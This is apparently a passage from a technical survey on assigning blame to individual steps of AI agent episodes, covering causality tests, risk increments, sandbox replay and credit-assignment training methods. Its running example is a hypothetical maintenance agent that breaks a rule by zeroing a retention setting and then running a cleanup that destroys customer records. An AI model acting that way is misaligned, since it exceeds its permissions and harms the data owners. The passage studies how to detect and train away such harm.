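| Last step at which the agent could still avoid the harm | 31 | 40 |
| First step that broke a rule against changing retention settings | 6 | 6 |

The executing step is the easiest to find, because the developers only have to check after each step whether the records still exist. But an episode may have no executing step, as in the variant with the nightly job.

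If the agent ever had a chance to prevent the harm, there is always a last step at which it could still do so, but that step can be arbitrary. In the variant, the agent could restore the setting at any time up to step 40, so step 40 counts as the causal step even if the agent only listed a directory there. The definition also depends on what "could" means, because restoring the setting at step 40 may be technically possible but very unlikely if the agent no longer has the edit in its context.

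A definition based on rules doesn't depend on the outcome, so it also catches the edit in the episode that ended early. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) distinguishes this approach, which compares behaviour with a set of rules, from one that looks at outcomes. The result depends on how good the rules are. If the company had no rule about retention settings but required a fresh backup before every cleanup, the first violation would move to step 31. A rule violation at step 3 may also have nothing to do with the lost records.

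The same paper concludes that no method of assigning blame is best overall, because the properties people want from one conflict. Training has the narrower purpose of changing the probabilities of actions so that harm becomes rarer. A definition that suits an accident report may therefore be a poor one for training.

### The but-for test and its failures

Developers still need a definition of the initiating step that they can apply to an unfamiliar episode. The usual starting point is the but-for test from law, under which an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the action. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes this test.

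Both the edit and the cleanup pass this test, because the cleanup would have deleted only expired records without the edit, and the records would have survived until the final check without the cleanup. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) analyses a forest fire with the same structure, in which the forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist lights a fire. Each is a but-for cause and has full responsibility, so the test gives no reason to penalize either the edit or the cleanup more than the other.

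The test can also count too many things as causes. In Grigorev's Terraform incident, the agent's unpacking of the archive and its destroy command both pass, and so does the absence of the state file from the new laptop, which the agent did not cause.

In other cases no single step passes the test. Suppose the agent writes 0 into one configuration file at step 6 and into another at step 12, and the cleanup script uses the lower of the two values. Undoing either edit alone doesn't save the records, so neither edit passes. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) describes the same problem with two arsonists, each of whom drops a match that would have been enough to burn down the forest.

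One remedy is to apply the test under a hypothetical condition. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the arsonist is a cause because the fire would depend on the match if lightning had not struck. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an action's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each of the two edits would get 1/2. Shapley values, which *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses in reinforcement learning, are another way to divide credit between actions.

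The test also fails when one cause produces the outcome before another can. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test. Halpern solves this by holding other facts at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw.

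The agent's cleanup at step 31 is like Suzy's throw if the nightly job would have deleted the same records a few hours later. Under Halpern's definition, the cleanup is a cause of the loss because the nightly job did not actually delete the records. That is a sensible account of what happened but a poor basis for training, because the nightly job would still delete the records if the agent learned to skip the cleanup.

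Changing one action can also change the agent's later actions, which makes attribution harder. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and always poisons it unless it already contains poison. If the assassin skips the first chance, the victim still dies, because the assassin takes the second. An agent could similarly check the retention setting again at step 10 and set it to 0 if it wasn't already. Replaying the episode with only step 6 changed would then produce the same harm, so the edit at step 6 would wrongly appear not to have caused it.

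Under their definition, an action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the alternative run. The first poisoning meets this condition, but the assassin's later abstention does not, so the definition treats the abstention as a fixed background condition. The researchers tested several definitions on the card game Goofspiel, so the outcomes were game results, not harms. In most games with 12 actions, at least three actions violated the condition under the but-for test, and at least two did under Halpern's definition. Correcting the violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method.

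All these definitions assume that someone knows what would have happened in a particular episode if a step had been different. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when an agent chooses its actions at random, different causal models can give the same probabilities but different answers about a single alternative outcome. Lindner and colleagues, following an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual runs. Developers can then measure how much each step changed the chance of harm, provided they decide what to compare the step with.

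### The reference action

The reference action can be doing nothing, a new action sampled from the policy, or a corrected action. In the retention example, changing the reference action can reverse the ranking of the edit and the cleanup. Each number below is the probability of harm after the actual action minus the probability after the reference action.

| Reference action | Edit at step 6 | Cleanup at step 31 |
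|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Redraw from the policy | 0.75 − 0.281 = 0.469 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Corrected action | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The corrected action at step 6 is to leave the setting at 30, and at step 31 it is to restore the setting before running the cleanup. When each step is compared with doing nothing or with its corrected action, the cleanup looks worse than the edit, because the cleanup makes the loss certain. The edit looks worse when each step is compared with a redraw.

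The difference arises because a redraw may produce the same action again. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the actual action, the comparison with a redraw equals $1-\pi(a)$ times the comparison with the policy's other actions. The agent makes the edit with probability 3/8, so the edit's value falls from 0.75 to 5/8 of that, or about 0.47. It runs the cleanup with probability 3/4, so the cleanup's value falls from 1 to 0.25.

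A baseline of doing nothing has the advantage of not depending on the agent's policy, but it is not always safe. For example, Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if the agent driving it stops acting. They want the baseline to be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline only to represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for bad outcomes it did not cause. They also note that "doing nothing" can be hard to express as a policy when the environment offers no such action. For a language-model agent, even an empty command adds text to the context and may change what the agent does next.

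A redraw always produces an action that the agent might really take, but it is a poor way to detect harm from ingrained habits. If the agent made the edit 99% of the time, the harm probability would already be 0.743 before step 6, and the edit would raise it by less than 0.01. The agent could still learn from the other 1% of episodes, where leaving the setting alone would have an advantage of +0.743, but only 7.7% of groups of eight episodes would contain one.

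A corrected action avoids this problem because the comparison doesn't depend on how often the agent behaves correctly. But someone has to supply the correction, and there may be several reasonable ones, such as leaving the setting at 30, raising it, or asking an administrator first.

### Risk increments

For training with a policy gradient, the redraw is the natural reference, because the advantage also compares an action with the policy's average. Let $p_t$ be the harm probability just before step $t$, assuming that the agent continues under its current policy. The risk increment of step $t$ is

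$$\Delta_t=p_{t+1}-p_t$$

The edit raises the harm probability from 0.281 to 0.75, and the cleanup raises it to 1. These increments, 0.469 and 0.25, are the same as in the comparison with a redraw. The other 38 steps leave the harm probability unchanged, so their increments are zero.

The increments of an episode always add up to its outcome minus the initial harm probability, because every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

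$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t=p_{T+1}-p_1$$

For a harmed episode, the sum is 1 − 0.281 = 0.719. The table gives the increments for all eight episodes.

| Episodes | Change of risk at step 6 | Change of risk when the agent runs or omits the cleanup | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with edit and cleanup | +0.469 | +0.25 | +0.719 |
| 1 with edit, no cleanup | +0.469 | −0.75 | −0.281 |
| 4 with cleanup only | −0.281 | 0 | −0.281 |
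| 1 with neither | −0.281 | 0 | −0.281 |

The edit now gets the same blame in all three episodes that contain it, including the one where the records survived. The cleanup gets blame only when it follows the edit, so the agent has no reason to avoid the cleanup on servers with a normal setting.

These increments become the advantages of the policy gradient when the sign is reversed. An episode's reward is −1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is $V(s_t)=-p_t$. If the result of each action is certain, then $Q(s_t,a_t)=-p_{t+1}$, and

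$$A_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)=-p_{t+1}+p_t=-\Delta_t$$

The edit's advantage is therefore −0.469 and the cleanup's is −0.25. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) derive the same kind of sum for rewards in general. They treat the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the total reward.

When the environment is partly random, an increment also includes luck. Suppose a restart command corrupts a customer table one time in ten, and the harm probability was close to zero before the command. The agent's contribution is the rise to 0.1, whatever happens next. Luck then adds 0.9 if the table is corrupted and −0.1 if it isn't. Pan and Schölkopf represent luck as the advantage of an imaginary second agent, nature, which chooses the next state. Luck averages out over many episodes but adds noise when there are few, so the developers would do better to average over several possible results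 of the same command.

Risk increments also solve the open-door problem. If the agent restored the retention setting at step 20, the harm probability would fall from 0.75 to 0, and the restoration would have an advantage of +0.75. The agent could not gain by repeating the mistake and repairing it again, because the new edit would have an advantage of −0.75.

The time window still matters because it determines which losses count as harm. In the table, the agent that stops before the cleanup gets an advantage of +0.75 for stopping, although the setting is still 0. If the developers wait for the nightly job, every edited episode ends in harm, so the harm probability is 0.375 before the edit and 1 after it. The edit's increment rises to 0.625, while the cleanup's increment and the advantage for stopping early both fall to zero.

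### Causal effect and blame

A risk increment measures an action's effect on the chance of harm, whereas moral and legal blame also depend on what the agent knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern separate the two by defining an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, only one rifle contains live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. They also describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. A court may care less about what the doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known.

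Suppose the server's documentation wrongly stated that a retention period of 0 means "keep forever", and the agent therefore saw only a 5% chance that the edit would lead to lost records. The agent's degree of blame would be about 0.05 on Chockler and Halpern's definition. The edit's risk increment would still be 0.469, because the false documentation doesn't protect the records.

Penalizing an excusable mistake can still be useful in training, because it may make the agent more likely to test an unfamiliar setting before relying on it. Training also averages the penalty over situations that look the same to the agent. If a setting of 0 deleted records on only one server in ten, and the agent could not tell the servers apart, the edit's average penalty would be a tenth as large.

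The increment does not depend on the agent's intention. An agent that set the retention period to 0 to destroy the records would get the same penalty for that step as one that misread the documentation, if both were equally likely to make the edit and to run the cleanup afterwards.

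## Replaying the episode from restored sandbox states

The retention-setting example assumes that the developers know the harm probability before every step. For a real agent they have to estimate it, most directly by counterfactual replay. They repeatedly restore the sandbox to an earlier state, let the agent continue, and count how often the customer records disappear. The harm rate in replays from just after a step, minus the rate in replays from just before it, estimates the step's risk increment.

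### The procedure

Developers can restore only what they saved, so the work begins during the original episode. The harness records every model response, every tool result and every other input that might differ the second time, such as random seeds, the time of day and replies from other machines. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, does its recording in a layer between the agent and its tools, through which every tool call has to pass. The harness also takes snapshots of the sandbox between steps. After a harmed episode, the developers then work through five stages:

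1. Restore the snapshot from just before the chosen step, together with the text that the agent had read by then.
2. Redraw the action from the policy, or replace it with a particular action, such as leaving the retention setting at 30.
3. Let the agent finish the episode with working tools. The recorded results no longer suffice, because the agent may issue commands that it never issued in the original run.
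4. Check the records, then repeat from the same snapshot to collect more outcomes.
5. Compare the harm rates from different states or actions, with a confidence interval for each.

Suppose that 6 of 20 continuations from just before step 6 destroy the records, and 15 of 20 from just after it. The edit's estimated increment is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, close to the true value of 0.469. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples, run from 0.15 to 0.52 before the step and from 0.53 to 0.89 after it. They don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

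### What has to be restored

The easiest way to replay an episode is to give the model the text log up to some step and let it continue in a new sandbox. This can fail completely for delayed harms. In the log up to step 6, the retention period has been changed to 0, but on the new server it is still 30. So when the agent runs the cleanup, the script deletes only expired records, and the edit looks harmless in every continuation.

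Copying the files back restores the setting, but running programs also hold state in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that files and processes have to be restored together, because a process restored alone works with files that have changed since, and a process left running while the files are restored still holds in memory contents that no longer exist on disk. For example, a cleanup service that read the retention period after step 6 could keep using 0 even though the restored file contains 30. The developers could instead rerun every earlier command from the beginning, but *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) warns that the results may differ because of timing, background activity or the replies of remote services.

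The replay also needs to restore the clock. Suppose the developers replay the episode 31 days later and the sandbox uses the current date. Every record in the snapshot is then more than 30 days old, so the cleanup deletes them all even if the agent leaves the setting at 30. The harm probability would appear to be 0.75 both before and after step 6, so the edit would get no blame.

Restoring a sandbox doesn't bring back data stored elsewhere. Dong and colleagues note that undoing remote changes such as database writes requires cooperation from the remote service, for example through a transaction it can cancel. If the customer records were in a remote database, the first continuation that destroyed them would leave them missing for all later ones, so the developers would need a copy of the database inside the sandbox. *Planarian* (2026) addresses the broader problem of saving and restoring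 both local and remote state.

Even inside the sandbox, a snapshot may be incomplete. DeltaBox runs many branches in one virtual machine, and they share all files outside the task's code repository. A retention setting in a system directory would therefore stay at 0 after a rollback, and an edit to it in one continuation would affect the others. This design is reasonable for software repair, where the agent works mainly in the repository, but poor for tracing harm on a whole server.

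The model also has its own state, the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens as it writes. Feeding the text back makes the model recompute these results, and the rounding can come out differently. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured how this affects estimates of the credit due to single tokens. With four continuations per estimate, estimates from re-fed text disagreed with those from the resumed cache in 33.8% of 636 cases. Repeated runs from the resumed cache disagreed with each other in 15.1%. With software whose rounding doesn't depend on how the hardware groups its work, the disagreement fell to zero.

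These figures measure agreement between estimates, not harm or task success. Rounding probably affects which continuation the model happens to write more than it affects the probabilities, so it should distort a harm rate over many continuations less than a missing file would. Zhang recommends that researchers report which hidden states they restored and repeat supposedly identical branches to measure the remaining noise.

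### What snapshots cost

Dong and colleagues timed six ways of saving and restoring a sandbox while agents searched over alternative solutions to software-repair tasks. Each search saved about 26 states and restored about 28.

| Method | Average time to save (ms) | Average time to restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, rerun earlier commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual machine with disk snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
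| Process snapshots with file copies | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what changed. A single step altered about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files on average. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer that the agent has been writing to and puts an empty layer on top. To save the process, it keeps a frozen copy that it can clone later. It does both while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving doesn't delay the agent. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox and also ran the systems they compared it with, so an independent measurement would be useful.

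Running 20 continuations from each of 40 steps requires 800 restorations. Rerunning earlier commands to restore the states would take about 3.2 hours in total, while E2B would take less than six minutes and DeltaBox 1.5 seconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which presents another system for copying live sandboxes, notes that agents explore fewer alternatives when they have to relaunch their tools every time they go back.

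Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Huang and colleagues calculate that 256 sandboxes of 4 GB each fill 1 TB. Their system lets copies of a sandbox share all memory that they haven't changed. When they trained a model on desktop and web tasks, the system reduced peak memory by 30% and 43% compared with two existing systems. It also collected episodes 23% faster, partly by reusing the results of tool calls from earlier episodes. The reward, which measured task success, stayed the same.

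To save space, the system keeps snapshots only at selected steps and reruns the commands in between, which brings back some of the risk that a command gives a different result. DeltaBox has an optional mode that reduces this risk by skipping snapshots only after commands that can't change files, such as searching or listing. These commands accounted for 77% of the checkpoints in one measurement.

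### When a comparison identifies a cause

Zhang states exactly what a replay measures and what a text log may fail to reveal. For a step $u$ with actual action $a$ and reference action $a'$, the survey defines the contrast

$$\Delta_u(q;\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a})-R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a'})\;\middle|\;z_u^-\text{ matched},\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\right]$$

Here $R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a})$ is the final reward when the agent takes action $a$ at step $u$, and $q$ is the distribution of the reference action. The state $z_u^-$ includes everything from before step $u$ that can affect the outcome. The symbol $\rho$ stands for the rules that apply afterwards, namely the continuing policy, the time window, the harm check and the treatment of randomness. Changing any of these choices changes the quantity, as the different reference actions for the edit showed.

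According to Zhang's first proposition, replay estimates this contrast without bias if the developers restore the same state before both actions, both actions are possible in that state, and both branches follow the same rules $\rho$. They don't need to know why the agent chose its original action. The first condition is the hard one to meet because $z_u^-$ covers the files, processes, clock and databases as well as the text.

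The second proposition is that without restoration, even the sign of the contrast can be impossible to determine. Zhang's proof uses a hidden variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's action always equals the hidden variable, the text log is always the same, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose half the servers are type A and half are type B. The agent learns each server's type from a tool result that the log leaves out. It deletes a cache on type A and keeps it on type B, and the records always survive. The table shows two possible worlds that fit these observations.

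| World | Server | Records if the agent deletes the cache | Records if the agent keeps the cache | Effect of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | intact (observed) | lost | +1 |
| First | B | intact | intact (observed) | 0 |
| Second | A | intact (observed) | intact | 0 |
| Second | B | lost | intact (observed) | −1 |

Deleting the cache improves the average outcome by 1/2 in the first world and worsens it by 1/2 in the second. The logs are identical in both worlds because the agent never tries the other action on the same type of server, so no one can work out from the logs which world is real. The developers can find out with a replay, in which they restore a type A server, make the agent keep the cache, and look at the records.

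The proof works only if an action depends on something missing from the log. A language model chooses its response from the text in its context plus random sampling. If the log contains that whole context, hidden facts about the server can influence the choice only through that text. Developers could then compare the outcomes of different actions after the same text without restoring the sandbox, provided the agent sometimes takes each action. The obstacle is that long texts rarely occur twice.

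### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) intervenes on the steps of a recorded run and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. The tool treats the run as a structural causal model, in which earlier variables and chance determine each later variable. It offers five interventions, and after each one the agent makes all later decisions again.

| Intervention | What it changes | Possible use in the retention example |
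|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Redraws an action from the same policy | Let the agent decide again at step 6 |
| `do_action` | Forces a particular action | Leave the setting at 30 |
| `do_observation` | Replaces the result of a tool call | Correct a manual that gives the wrong meaning of 0 |
| `do_context` | Edits the earlier text | Remove a sentence from the instructions |
| `do_policy` | Switches to another model from that step on | Let a different model finish the maintenance |

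Shah also reports how often a replayed model repeats its original action, because the outputs of hosted models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its actions exactly.

To find the causal step, the tool resamples each step in turn, runs several continuations, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run. In the retention example, the exact results for a harmed episode would be as follows.

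| Redrawn step | Harm probability after the redraw | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any of steps 1 to 6 | 0.281 | 0.719 |
| Any of steps 7 to 31 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Any of steps 32 to 40 | 1 | 0 |

Redrawing step 2 reduces the harm probability as much as redrawing step 6, although step 2 had nothing to do with the loss. This is because the agent then makes its later choices again, including the one at step 6. If the developers used these reductions as penalties, the penalties across 31 steps would total 10.6, whereas the whole episode raised the harm probability by only 0.719.

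Shah attributes the harm to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This rule finds the last point at which a new decision can still prevent the harm. It works well in Shah's own example, a support agent that decides to pay an improper refund and then calls the refund tool. The call follows almost automatically from the decision, so redrawing the call changes little and the rule selects the decision. In the retention example, the maintenance agent skips the cleanup at step 31 a quarter of the time, so the rule selects the cleanup. If the agent always ran the cleanup, the rule would select the edit instead.

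Developers can locate the edit from the same continuations by subtracting successive effects. If $p_k$ is the harm probability before step $k$, redrawing that step in a harmed episode lowers harm by $1-p_k$, and

$$(1-p_k)-(1-p_{k+1})=p_{k+1}-p_k=\Delta_k$$

The reduction falls by 0.469, from 0.719 to 0.25, after the edit at step 6, and by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0, after the cleanup at step 31. These drops equal the two steps' risk increments, and the reduction does not change at any other step.

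The latest-step rule is also sensitive to false alarms, because it picks the last step whose interval excludes zero. In a noisier episode with nine harmless steps after the cleanup, at least one of those steps' 95% intervals would wrongly exclude zero 37% of the time, if the errors were independent. The rule would then pick a step that came after the damage.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

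When two steps cause a harm only in combination, effects measured one step at a time add up to more than the total. Shah therefore includes a second estimator based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Let $v(S)$ be the harm probability when the steps in the set $S$ keep their original actions and the agent redraws all others. The Shapley value of step $i$ is

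$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(S_i\cup\{i\})-v(S_i)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $S_i$ is the set of steps that come before $i$ in a given order. The formula fixes the steps one after another, notes how much each raises the harm probability, and averages over all possible orders.

Only two steps matter in the retention example, so there are two orders to consider.

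| Order in which the actions are fixed | Rise due to the edit | Rise due to the cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, then cleanup | 0.75 − 0.281 = 0.469 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Cleanup, then edit | 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 | 0.375 − 0.281 = 0.094 |
| Average | 0.547 | 0.172 |

The values add up to 0.719, the same total as the risk increments. The increments are the first row, since they fix the actions in the order they happened. The Shapley value gives the edit a larger share because it also counts the case where the cleanup was going to happen anyway.

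That may be the fairer division for an accident report. For training, it has a drawback in the safe episodes where the agent ran the cleanup without the edit. Holding the cleanup fixed first raises the harm probability from 0.281 to 0.375, because the redrawn step 6 might be an edit. Averaged over both orders, the cleanup gets a blame of 0.047, while an agent that skipped it would get a credit of 0.141. Training on these numbers would discourage a harmless cleanup on a server with a normal setting, where the risk increment is zero.

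With many steps, there are too many orders to evaluate them all. Shah's estimator samples random orders and also uses the reverse of each one to reduce noise. It measures $v(S)$ again whenever a set recurs, because reusing an old value would make the confidence intervals too narrow. It never stops an order early, since that could leave out an important late step. For 40 steps and 20 continuations per set, a single order takes about 800 continuations, and the estimator needs many orders.

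Shah tested both estimators on small artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model in which the middle step decided the outcome, the latest-step rule found that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, with an unrounded sum of 0.909. The exact sum is $1-q^2=0.91$, where $q$ is the probability that a step goes wrong, so $q$ must be 0.3 and the exact values are 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

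These tests show that the estimators give correct results when the model is simple and there are very few steps. They did not involve a language model, task success or harm. The demonstration with the support agent used mocked tools that gave reproducible results, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. The tool therefore does not solve the problem of restoring the server, which matters most for delayed harms.

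### How many continuations a replay takes

A continuation from step $k$ of a 40-step episode takes $41-k$ steps. Twenty continuations from every step take

$$20\sum_{k=1}^{40}(41-k)=20\times 820=16{,}400$$

steps, which is 51 times as many as all eight training episodes together. At five seconds per step, this would be almost 23 hours of agent time for one harmed episode, though the developers could run many continuations in parallel. Fast snapshots don't reduce this cost, because the agent still has to perform the steps.

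A binary search takes less computation. The developers estimate the harm probability at the start and in the middle of the episode, decide which half contains the large rise, and repeat with that half. In the retention example, they would test the states before steps 1, 21, 11, 6, 8 and 7, and find that the risk rises at step 6. With 20 continuations per state, the search takes 120 continuations instead of 800. The number of steps falls by a smaller factor, from 16,400 to 3,840, because most of the continuations start early in the episode and so run longer. OmegaPRM, a method for labelling the steps of mathematical solutions, uses a similar divide-and-conquer strategy.

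The search assumes a single large jump in risk. Here it finds the edit but misses the smaller rise at the cleanup. If the agent broke the setting, repaired it and broke it again, the search could end at either mistake. Sampling error can also lead the search into the wrong half of the episode. Suppose the developers search the first half whenever the harm rate measured from the midpoint exceeds 0.64, halfway between 0.281 and 1. The true probability there is 0.75, but 20 continuations will give a rate below 0.64 about 10% of the time, and the search will then end at the cleanup.

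Noise is also a problem when testing every step. With 20 continuations per state, the standard error of the estimated increment is 0.14 for the edit and 0.10 for the cleanup. The edit would usually stand out, but one or two of the 29 harmless steps before the cleanup would appear by chance to raise the risk as much as the cleanup does.

Rare harms don't make replay much harder once the developers have a harmed episode. Even if the harm probability starts at 0.01, its changes across the steps of that episode must add up to 0.99. It is harder to find a risky step in an episode that ended safely. To distinguish a harm probability of 0.05 from one of 0.01 by two standard errors, the developers would need about 140 continuations from each state.

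Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise. In the retention example, an episode with the edit and one with a redrawn step 6 would then either both run the cleanup or both skip it. This lowers the variance of the difference between two paired continuations from 0.390 to 0.249, so the same precision takes 36% fewer continuations. Shah considers shared randomness difficult for language models whose contexts have diverged. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) implements it by tying the random numbers for each token to its position in the episode. It also tests only some of the steps, favouring those where a different choice seems likely to change the outcome and the test needs little computation. The paper used this method to train agents that answer questions by searching, so the reward measured task success.

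### Replay with corrected actions

Two projects replace actions with corrections instead of sampling new ones, and both use the results for diagnosis. *AgenTracer* (2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems. In failed runs, it replaced actions with corrected ones to find the decisive error. In successful runs, it inserted a fault and kept the runs that then failed, so the wrong step was already known. It used the resulting set of more than 2,000 labelled failures to train a separate model to locate errors. It did not train the acting agents, and the failures were failed tasks rather than harms.

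An inserted fault is a reliable label only if the run would otherwise have succeeded. If someone inserted a harmless command at step 3 of a safe maintenance episode and let the agent choose its later actions again, 28% of the runs would still lose records, and the label would wrongly identify the harmless command as the cause.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a language model for three small corrections of each step in a failed run. A step is causally responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success:

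$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\in\{1,2,3\}}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{the run succeeds with correction }k\text{ of step }i\right]$$

Taking the best of three attempts is risky when the agent acts at random. In a harmed maintenance episode, three attempts with a pointless correction at step 12 would produce at least one run without the cleanup 58% of the time. If the pointless correction came before step 6, this would happen 98% of the time. The score works better when everything after the correction is deterministic, as in a fixed computer program. Even then, like the but-for test, it can't distinguish the edit from the cleanup. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by replay, likewise cautions that an effective correction need not be at the earliest cause.

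CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing. In all four areas, the outcome was task success. Only the 201 programming repairs were checked by running the corrected version. In the other three areas a model predicted the outcome, so 64% of the repairs rest on predictions. The published programming counts are also inconsistent, because the 523 successes and 488 failures total more than the 947 problems. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest using pairs of wrong and corrected steps as training data, but their four measures cover only diagnosis and repair.

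### Replay during training

In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PROVER, which replays only two states per group of episodes. In groups of eight where one to three episodes succeeded, a language-model judge compares the shortest success with the failures and picks a segment of up to four steps that may explain the difference. PROVER then restores the states just before and just after the segment and runs eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher after the segment, PROVER adds the increase to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment.

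The researchers trained models with about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on household tasks, a simulated shop and question answering. The average task score was 59.4% for the smaller model and 64.4% for the larger, compared with 54.1% and 60.1% under GRPO. GRPO with a matching number of extra episodes reached only 53.6% and 59.8%, so the additional sampling doesn't explain the gain. The choice of segment mattered, since the larger model averaged 59.7% with random segments, slightly below plain GRPO. Each score comes from three evaluation runs, which may understate how much the results vary between training runs.

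With PROVER, the larger model generated only 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens per update than with GRPO, depending on the task. On the household tasks, PROVER generated 243,000 tokens per update, compared with 421,000 for a method that tested several points in every eligible successful episode.

PROVER only adds bonuses, so it doesn't test penalties. A version for harm could compare a harmed episode with the safe ones and increase the penalty on a segment if the harm rate rises across it. If the judge picked step 6 in the retention example, 16 continuations would take 552 steps and would show a rise about 97% of the time. If the judge picked the wrong segment, the computation would usually be wasted, and it could also penalize a harmless segment. Because PROVER ignores negative estimates, the errors don't cancel out. If the harm rate were 0.5 both before and after a harmless segment, eight continuations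 from each side would still give it an average extra penalty of 0.10. Keeping the negative estimates would remove this bias.

Other training methods also branch from intermediate states but choose them differently. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) looks for runs in which the agent took different actions from matching states, and starts a new branch with the alternative action. *ASCT* (2026) restores a shared beginning, tries several of the permitted actions and trains the agent on the differences. Its reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for the resources used to produce it, so it would not penalize an action that damaged something outside the answer unless the developers added a check for that damage.

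## Estimating blame from episodes already collected

Testing every step of one harmed episode by replay takes 16,400 extra agent steps and requires restoring the server exactly. Training already produces groups of episodes for the same task, and several methods score individual steps using only those episodes. Some compare different actions taken from the same state. Others compare how probable an action was beforehand with how probable it looks given the outcome. The experiments with all of these methods measured task success and did not measure harm.

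### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which keeps GRPO's score for the whole episode and adds a score for each step. GiGPO looks for states that occur more than once in a group of episodes, collects the actions that the agent took there, and compares what followed:

$$A^S(a_t)=\frac{R_t-\text{mean}(R)}{F}$$

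Here $R_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and the mean covers all visits to the same state. $F$ is either the standard deviation of those rewards or 1.

Suppose the state in the retention-setting example includes the retention setting, the eight episodes differ only in the edit and the cleanup, and there is no discount. With the standard deviation as $F$, the step scores are as follows.

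| Steps | Two harmed episodes | Edited episode without loss | Five unedited episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | −1.732 | +0.577 | +0.577 |
| 7 to 31 | −0.707 | +1.414 | 0 |
| 32 to 40 | 0 | ended | 0 |

Up to step 6, all eight episodes are in the same state, so the scores equal GRPO's. After the edit, the unedited episodes form their own group, in which every reward is 0, so the cleanup gets no blame on a server with a normal setting. In the edited group, the cleanup gets −0.707, and stopping before the cleanup gets +1.414.

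The irrelevant steps between the edit and the cleanup also get nonzero scores, but these cancel. If the agent listed a log directory at step 20 in all three edited episodes, the listing would get −0.707 twice and +1.414 once, for a total of zero. Under GRPO, its total was −2.887. State matching wouldn't help if the listing came at step 3, because all eight episodes are still in the same state then, and the total would again be −2.887.

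GiGPO adds the step score to the episode score, so each step of a harmed episode still gets GRPO's −1.732. When Feng and colleagues removed either score, task success fell.

The choice of $F$ matters more for delayed harms than for quick ones. As calculated earlier, a discount of 0.95 per step leaves the edit with only −0.17. Setting $F$ to the standard deviation restores the edit's score of −1.732, because the discount shrinks every reward in the group by the same factor. With $F=1$, the edit's score stays small.

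### What counts as the same state

The agent may see little of the server at step 31, perhaps only a prompt and a list of pending jobs. If the developers match states using only that text, all eight episodes fall into one group. The cleanup's scores then add up to −1.155, the same total as under uniform spreading.

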